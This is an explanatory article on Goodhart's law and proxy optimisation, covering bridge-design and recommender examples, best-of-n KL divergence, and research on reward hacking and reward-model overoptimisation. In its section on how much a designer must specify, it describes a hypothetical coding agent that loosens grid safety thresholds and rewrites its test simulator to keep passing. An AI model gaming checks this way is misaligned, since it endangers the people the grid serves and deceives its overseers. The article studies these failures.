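# How optimising a fixed objective narrows candidate solutions, and whether diverse archives preserve alternatives

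## What does it mean to narrow a set of candidates, and what would preserve it?

Optimisation is a search for the option that scores highest on some measure. Engineers optimise designs, firms optimise sales figures, and AI developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well. In each case the search keeps or drops an option according to its score alone. If the measure is flawed, the highest-scoring option may be a bad one. Even if the measure is sound, the search discards most of the options it finds, including some that people might have wanted later. Some search methods try to avoid this loss by keeping an archive of different solutions instead of only the highest-scoring one.

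A designer has a program that generates bridge designs, all of which meet the legal load limits. She generates 1,000, keeps the cheapest by estimated construction cost and deletes the rest. Each design is a candidate, meaning any solution the search could produce. In other searches, a candidate might be a computer program, a way for a robot to walk or an answer to a question. The town wants a bridge that lasts, needs little upkeep and suits the river. A design's true value is how well it meets that standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. Estimated cost is the proxy, the measurable score she optimises in place of true value.

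She can lose in two ways by keeping only the cheapest design. It may make a bad bridge, perhaps because it uses cheaper steel that rusts in sea air. And even if it makes a good bridge, she no longer has the other 999 designs.

Either loss can happen without the other. Suppose the cheapest design really was the best of the thousand when she chose it, and she discarded the rest. Two years later the port asks for another four metres of clearance for ships. The winning design can't be raised that far, and the one that would have worked, ranked 412th, is gone. Now suppose she keeps all 1,000 files but still builds the bridge that rusts. She has lost no alternatives, but the town has a bad bridge. A better proxy would have prevented the rust but not the clearance problem.

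Narrowing here means that a search or a model can no longer produce some distinct candidates that it could produce before. If 990 designs were the same truss with different bolt spacings, a designer who deleted them would lose far fewer than 990 distinct alternatives.

### Goodhart's law

The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked him to estimate how much money people would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. His results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship, and the Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down within a couple of years. He attributes much of this to the banks,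 which responded to the new regime by competing for deposits with far better interest rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship failed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney: when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference volumes in 1976, and a bibliography from the bank identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. The best-known version is more general. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the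 auditing of British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* quotes her sentence: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

That is too strong as a universal claim, since a proxy can lose accuracy under selection and still point to good candidates. The expected damage depends on how the link between proxy and true value breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper expands on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which illustrates all four with basketball.

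Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. For example, height helps in basketball, but a scout who drafts on height alone will pass over a brilliant 6′3″ player for a less skilled seven-footer. In the simplest model, the proxy equals true value plus random error, so a candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. Suppose true value and error follow bell curves of equal width. Among 1,000 candidates, the top scorer's proxy score is about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above average, with roughly 2.3 coming from true value and 2.3 from luck. The best candidate in the set has a true value of about 3.2, so the search has probably missed it. With a million candidates, the winner's true value and luck each rise to about 3.4, so the winner is better even though its score overstates its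 true value by more.

For this reason Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four, and advises still choosing the candidate with the top score when it is the only problem. That advice works only when the errors are of similar size across the candidates. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average, yet one of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

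El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, favour the strong form. A search is over-optimising when the measure keeps rising while true value falls.

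Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates outside the range where the proxy was useful. Choosing basketball players by height works tolerably among people of ordinary height, but it fails completely for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to a limited range, such as a straight line to a nearly straight part of a curve. Or conditions may change at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can handle and the gauge starts to read low.

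*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example in which selecting on a proxy first raises true value and then lowers it. Candidates are plotted with the proxy on one axis and true value on the other. The two correlate, and no candidate lies outside a large circle centred on the average. Some candidates are drawn, and the one with the highest proxy is kept. At first, drawing more candidates improves the winner on both axes. With enough draws, the winner approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is at its maximum, and true value there is back at the average. The winner's position then depends on the boundary rather than the correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the proxy's record on ordinary candidates gives no warning of it.

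Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the proxy, not just select by it. A boy who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow has the causation backwards. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the measure without increasing what they have learned.

The boundaries of this category are less clear than its name suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers in place of human judges, that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, picking the longer of two existing answers should still help somewhat, because length remains correlated with information until the language model learns to pad its answers.

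Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to collect it. Goodhart's banks were closer to this case than to the scout's problem, and Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind the original law. But Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what the early formulations discussed.

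The bridge designer only ranks a finished list, so she has to worry about noise and extreme values. If outside firms submit the designs and know that she ranks them by cost, some estimates will be low for reasons unrelated to engineering. If noise is her only problem and the errors are of similar size, the design with the lowest estimate is still her best bet. Keeping that design and deleting the other 999 narrows the set, even though the proxy hasn't failed in any significant way.

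### How hard a search selects

All four mechanisms get worse as the search optimises harder. *Goodhart's Law*, a page on the LessWrong forum, states the law in terms of "optimization pressure", which researchers commonly measure in two ways. One is the number of candidates compared, which is 1,000 for the bridges. The other is KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised distribution of candidates has moved from the starting one. Each candidate's probability under the optimised process is divided by its probability under the original one, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over what the optimised process returns. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and is zero if the process has not changed.

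For the designer's method, which researchers call best-of-n sampling, there is a simple formula. Rank everything the generator could produce by score, and let u be a design's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density, taken over winners, is

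log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 12.8 for n = 1,000,000, so drawing a thousand times as many designs adds only about 6.9 nats. For a process that always returned a design from the generator's top thousandth, the figure would be log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The figure for the best of 1,000 draws is about one nat lower because it lands in that top thousandth only about 63% of the time.

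Earlier papers on language models treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every outcome is improbable, so that the n draws almost never repeat. They showed that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely outcome. For n = 1,000, if no design has a probability above one in a hundred million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 nats. Long texts can meet a condition like that, but short answers often will not.

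Their counterexample has two outcomes that are equally likely before selection, one scoring higher than the other. The worse outcome is selected only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the value given by the formula grows without limit.

The same example shows why KL divergence cannot be used to measure narrowing. Beirami and colleagues want it small because a small value implies that a model has largely kept its original abilities. Yet after ten draws, the process returns the lower-scoring outcome only once in 1,024 tries, so half of the original alternatives have almost vanished at a divergence of less than 0.7 nats. The bound on the divergence also does not depend on the quality of the proxy. It is 5.9 nats whether 1,000 bridges are ranked by cost or by the alphabetical order of their file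 names.

### What preserving alternatives could mean

An archive is a store of past candidates that a search keeps because they differ from one another. The search can continue from any of them, or a person can choose among them later. (The algorithms that fill such archives come later, under novelty search and quality-diversity.)

"Preserving alternatives" could mean storing them, still being able to produce them, or being able to recognise their worth later. A search can do one of these without the others. If the designer copies all 1,000 files to a disk, she has stored them, and number 412 will be there when the port authority calls.

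If she deletes the files but leaves her program alone, it can still produce every design it could before. That may not help much in practice, because a design that appears once in a million draws will take about a million draws, on average, to turn up again. She could also damage the program itself by adjusting it to imitate its own winners. Developers do something similar with language models. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 used best-of-n outputs for further training. Sampling many answers and choosing one doesn't change the model, but training on the chosen answers changes what it is likely to produce next. A file of old answers would still contain them even if the model could no longer produce them after that training.

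Preserving alternatives also doesn't ensure that the designer will recognise a useful one. Suppose the disk is intact but each design is labelled only with its estimated cost. Number 412 then looks mediocre, 411 places behind the winner, and the ranking doesn't show that ships could pass under it. To find it, the designer needs to measure clearance as well, or have someone look at the drawings. If she can still check only cost, she will pick the same bridge even after searching the whole archive.

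## Why would optimising a proxy sacrifice what the proxy leaves out?

Optimising one attribute can leave others unharmed. Suppose the designer scores the thousand bridge designs on cheapness but not on how well their paint colour suits the river. If both attributes follow bell curves, the cheapest design is about 3.24 standard deviations above average in cheapness. Every colour of paint costs the same, so colour is uncorrelated with cheapness, and the cheapest design's colour is likely to suit the river no better or worse than that of a design picked at random.

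Rust resistance costs money, so cheap designs tend to have less of it. If the correlation between rust resistance and cheapness is −0.5, a design's expected rust resistance is −0.5 times its cheapness, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The winner is therefore expected to be about 1.6 standard deviations below average on rust resistance, and it has about a 97% chance of being worse than the average design. The cheapest of a million designs would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on cheapness and 2.4 below average on rust resistance. Her score leaves out both rust resistance and paint, but the search sacrifices rust resistance because it is negatively correlated with cheapness.

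The winner can still be better overall despite that sacrifice. If the town cares equally about cheapness and rust resistance, it gains 3.2 and loses 1.6, and searching harder increases the net gain. If it cares three times as much about rust resistance, it is worse off from the start. The total doesn't rise and then fall in either case, because a constant correlation means that each extra unit of cheapness always comes with a loss of half a unit of rust resistance. A proxy can help early and do harm later only if this trade-off gets worse as the search goes on.

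### A budget with worsening trade-offs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model in which optimising a proxy sacrifices what the proxy leaves out. A person wants a robot to improve the world, whose state is described by L attributes. True value, U, increases with every attribute. The person can write a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the proxy increases with each attribute it includes. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The robot moves the world continuously through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

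Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose one missing attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the budget. The robot could then use that budget to improve an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore could not have been the proxy's maximum.

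Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone need not be bad, because people might care so little about the missing attributes that minimising them is best. Whether true value falls depends on the trade-offs. They illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100 because user attention and screen space are limited. The designers find revenue easy to measure, engagement harder and well-being harder still, so they optimise the sum of revenue and engagement.

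The paper gives no starting values, so this example starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), a site with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and sets a floor of 0 for each attribute. The squares already add up to 100. Revenue and engagement then rise equally, while diversity and well-being fall equally to make room.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value | Diversity lost per extra unit of revenue |
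|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.3 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 | – |

At the start, each extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by only 0.3 units, so optimising the proxy increases true value. At (5, 5, 5, 5), an extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by a full unit, and true value peaks at 20. Beyond that point the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, and by the end the site is worse than it was before optimisation.

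Measuring more attributes helps, but in this example only a proxy that includes all four improves on the starting true value of 17.6. If the designers optimise the sum of J attributes, the true value ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three (for example, all but community well-being) and 20 for all four.

### What "arbitrarily costly" requires

The recommender's loss stops at 3.4 units because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. Yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the loss from an incomplete proxy as arbitrarily large. That claim comes from their second theorem, which requires compactness. In a space like this one, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend without limit. The theorem's condition, which ignores the floors at 0, is that for every level u, the states that satisfy the constraint and have a true value of at least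 u form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad.

According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if, for any level u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimisation ends with true value at or below u. The argument starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy value among those with true value at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise one the proxy includes. This increases the proxy value, so the proxy's maximum must lie among states with true value below u. The argument works only if the floor is low enough to allow that reduction.

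So the theorem implies that, for any disaster someone names, a low enough floor would permit it. It doesn't imply that any particular world will become arbitrarily bad. The recommender example can't illustrate this because its constraint suits the model only when attributes are 0 or above. Below 0, an attribute's square grows as the attribute falls, so lowering it further would use more of the budget.

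In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) imagines a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, optimising the proxy ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Lowering the floor for beauty to −10 would raise happiness by only another 0.07, and true value would end at −5.7. With a floor of −100, true value would end near −96, with almost no further gain in happiness.

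Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that optimisation does harm in a given case. Starting from (2, 2), with floors of 0, optimising happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), optimising the same proxy lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true value is passed through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, the condition no longer holds, but the ranking of states is unchanged and the optimiser still ends up in the same corner, so the proxy fails as before.

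He instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be above its floor today, and its fall to the floor must leave the world worse than today, whatever happens to the other attributes. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimisation eventually does harm. The recommender narrowly meets it, because with well-being at 0 the best possible total is 17.3, below the starting value of 17.6. But the condition isn't necessary for harm. A site that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a total of 16, doesn't meet it and still ends up worse off, at 14.1.

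Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, since the first theorem already puts the attribute at its minimum. But people can ask whether Actual Balance holds in a real case. In Neth's example, a university department optimises the number of papers it publishes, and the question is whether any number of extra papers could make up for the papers' significance falling to the minimum.

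### When a proxy can never mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study where optimisation ends up, while Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any step that improves the proxy could lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

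Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable even though it still omits the kitchen, so leaving something out is sometimes safe. Ignoring differences in importance can be safe too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both combined.

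These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom. One policy always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom on a coin toss. It scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 in true value, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Random choice lets a policy adjust those frequencies smoothly, and if the two rewards' weights point in different directions, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that already do well on the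 proxy are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists.

Hackability shows only that a wrong step exists, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative because a search may never take that step. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and consider proxies that correlate with true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. With the recommender's starting state as the baseline, its proxy fails this test from a start of 17.6 but would pass from a start of 12. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the base-policy definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and proves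 that a proxy repaired by its method passes the base-policy test. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system probably needs the comparison with a baseline, since almost every proxy fails the stricter test.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to solve the problem by specifying more of what she wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much more she would have to specify. In their model, she writes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

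Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could forbid either trick once she had thought of it, but they argue there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

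Their main theorem concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who supplies k bits of information can't produce a proxy with more than k bits of mutual information, so a lower bound on the second is also a lower bound on her work. If the agent is to reach a required level of true value, the mutual information must be at least

(1/p) × D.

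Here p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming for the most attainable outcome can bring it about. D is the KL divergence between two biased coin flips. One coin's probability of heads is the required level of true value, and the other's is roughly the level an agent would reach by optimising a reward unrelated to what anyone wanted. D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

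In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, so her proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top of every group. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per group. With a billion groups, she needs the product of the two, about 6.6 billion bits.

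That is only about 0.8 gigabytes, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at an amount too large to supply by suggesting that a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. The bound reaches a terabyte per outcome only if safe outcomes are as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion, which the theorem doesn't establish.

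The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad would give no information about a nearly identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into clusters, with the same reward throughout each cluster and independent rewards between clusters. This version depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cluster. They argue that this chance can be as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability instead varied independently within clusters, and each outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a cluster of ten million would almost certainly contain something the agent could reach, and most of the multiplier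 would vanish.

It is also unclear how many real systems the theoretical model describes. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. That may be true, but they also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions for that to future work. The theorem fits an agent that knows its surroundings very well and keeps planning towards a fixed score better than it fits a model that was only trained on such a score.

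### Limiting how far the optimiser goes

In the same model, a weaker optimiser can do better. Marklund and colleagues start with the policies that do best when chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. They then reward the agent for raising the proxy and penalise KL divergence from that set, with a parameter λ setting the optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy that fits within those bits and some positive λ give a higher true value than using no information. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law.

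The recommender behaves the same way, since stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5) yields 20. But Goldilocks' Law establishes only that a suitable pressure exists, not how to find it or how large the gain will be. Restraint also sacrifices some benefit when the proxy is good. The bridge designer could choose at random from the cheapest tenth of her designs, a method known as quantilisation. Her choice would then average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in cheapness instead of 3.24, and rust resistance would fall by 0.9 instead of 1.6. This nearly halves both the gain in cheapness and the loss of rust resistance, so if the town cares equally about the two, her choice would be worse for the town on average.

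Marklund and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe partly by what an agent would achieve if it optimised an unrelated reward very competently. They have since rejected that kind of threshold because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses baseline value and orthogonal value. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which the paper defines as the one with the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if it falls at least that fraction of the way from baseline to orthogonal value.

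In the grid-world example, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from people having already brought the world to a good state, and 3.7 comes from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half, because it would have lost half of the baseline value. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below baseline, but only slightly. The recommender's drop from 17.6 to 14.1 is harmful, but how catastrophic it is depends on the value of a site arranged without regard to anyone's wishes.

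### Attributes that don't compete, and goals that can be met

The argument from budgets applies only to attributes that use the same budget as the proxy. A worse colour scheme frees no money to make the bridge cheaper, so the proof that missing attributes fall to their floors does not cover it. Optimisation can even raise a missing attribute that is positively correlated with the proxy. At a correlation of +0.5, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of a thousand would be 1.6 standard deviations above average on that attribute. A search may also start with budget to spare. A recommender at (2, 2, 3, 3) uses only 26 of its 100 units, so it can raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each before it has to lower the other two attributes. This raises true value from 10 to 18.8. If optimisation then runs to the end, true value falls to 14.1, which is still higher than at the start.

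Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the proxy always increases with more of what it measures, but some goals can be fully met. Suppose the recommender's score ignores any revenue or engagement above 5. Raising them from 2 reaches that limit at (5, 5, 5, 5), and going further doesn't improve the score, so there is no reason to sacrifice diversity or well-being. A wasteful system could still sacrifice them, because the score is just as high at (5, 5, 0, 0), which is worth only 10.

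In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite world in which people and an agent each score every state from 0 to 1, so true value has a ceiling. The agent's scores are wrong for some share of the states. They call the agent's scores catastrophic if optimising them hard enough is guaranteed to drive true value to its minimum, which is a much stricter standard than true value falling below a baseline.

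If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong score can be enough to make the optimiser choose a disaster. In a railway example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls two switches. Its scores match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives the maximum score of 1 to the fourth, in which the trains crash. If people regard some states as perfect, and their scores take at least three different values, the number of errors needed to guarantee a disaster is one more than the number of perfect states. In a world of 1,000 states with 100 perfect ones, that is 101 errors. Because the agent's scale stops at 1, a wrongly scored disaster can at most tie with a correctly scored perfect state, and the optimiser might choose either. The agent must therefore score every perfect state wrongly as well to guarantee the disaster.

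These results describe the worst errors possible within a given error rate, not how likely those errors are. They suggest that people who would be fully content with many different outcomes can tolerate a less accurate proxy than people who want exactly one outcome. This may hold only in finite worlds, because in a continuous version of the model, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies exist no matter how strict a test the agent must pass.

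### Changing the proxy along the way

All of these losses come from holding one proxy fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy during optimisation can restore the gains. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of budget that increase uses. In the recommender, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current level. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should optimise revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop optimising.

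Their rule is to build each proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, let the robot work for a short time, then choose the attributes again. They prove that true value rises at every step until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal. For this to hold, the robot must not move so far between updates that the proxy goes out of date, and it must not waste resources. Without the second condition, the robot might raise revenue slightly while eliminating diversity, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

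That rule guarantees improvement but not the best possible state. To reach the optimum, the designers must also keep the robot from changing any attribute that the current proxy leaves out. They then pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and let the robot trade between them. From (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), trading between revenue and diversity brings both to 5 and raises the total to 18.8. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises the total to 20, which is the optimum. Two rounds are therefore enough, even though each proxy includes only two of the four attributes.

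Neth objects that this assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which attributes are most and least sensitive, the designers must measure every attribute and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to hold constant the attributes they can't measure. He suggests a less demanding method, "chill optimization", in which designers construct the best proxy they can, optimise it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This method isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum or even improve on the starting point, but it only requires people to know whether true value is rising or falling.

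It can be hard to tell when to stop optimising, because the damage may appear late or have some other cause, and stopping is only possible if people can switch the system off. Timing is also difficult because true value falls slowly at first and faster later. When the recommender's revenue and engagement each rise from 5 to 6, the proxy grows by 20% and true value falls from 20 to 19.5, which a noisy user survey could easily miss. The last 1% of growth in the proxy reduces true value by almost four times as much, and diversity and well-being have each already fallen from 6.78 to 1 before it begins.

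## What has been measured when proxies were optimised hard?

Over-optimisation is hard to measure because researchers need the true values of many candidates as well as their proxy scores. For a language model's answers, that normally means paying people to compare them. This gets expensive because the effect can be small and tracing a curve takes measurements at many levels of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

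### A large reward model in place of people

Their large model, which they call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They define an answer's true value as the score this model gives it. A language model writes pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model's scores determine which answer in each pair is marked as better. The proxies are smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 comparisons to predict those choices. The researchers then optimise answers for a proxy's score and plot the proxy and gold scores of those answers as the optimisation pressure increases. The gold scores do not affect the optimisation.

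They optimised in two ways: by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, as in the recommender example. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

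The researchers fitted α and β to their data. Roughly, α reflects how much true value early optimisation adds, and β reflects how soon further optimisation reduces it. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so they can be optimised harder before true value starts to fall.

In the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about the best of 150 answers, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about the best of 24 million. Moderate over-optimisation therefore loses part of the gain, and only a far harder search does worse than no optimisation. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Both zero points are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then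 successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, but that is only about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, and also more to do the same damage, so 10 nats isn't equivalent across the two methods. Their results look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

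Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The bell-curve model of regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline, because it implies that a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. If so, retraining the proxy on new comparisons of the optimised answers should help. Their formula implies that retraining at k equal stages over the same total distance would add βd log k to the final gold score, provided α and β stay the same at each stage. They left that prediction for others to test.

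The fall in true value in this experiment is measured only by the gold model, which learned to imitate human choices and has errors of its own. If it scores long answers too highly, for instance, padding will count as an improvement. The proxies also share the gold model's architecture, so they may share some of its mistakes.

### How far to optimise for a given amount of data

A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance in those experiments. More data raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

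√min(log M, K).

The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. A harder search helps until K passes log M, after which the data can't support any further gain.

In their theoretical model, every possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers suitable. Someone compares M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up. The average gain over choosing without any information then cannot exceed

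σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Both limits arise because the best of many draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. For large m, the highest of m draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log m) above average. A divergence of K lets the policy choose among roughly eᴷ answers, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those roughly 2pM answers.

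If one answer in 200 suits a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed about 2.0σ with 600 comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 4.0σ, so 500 times as much data only doubles it.

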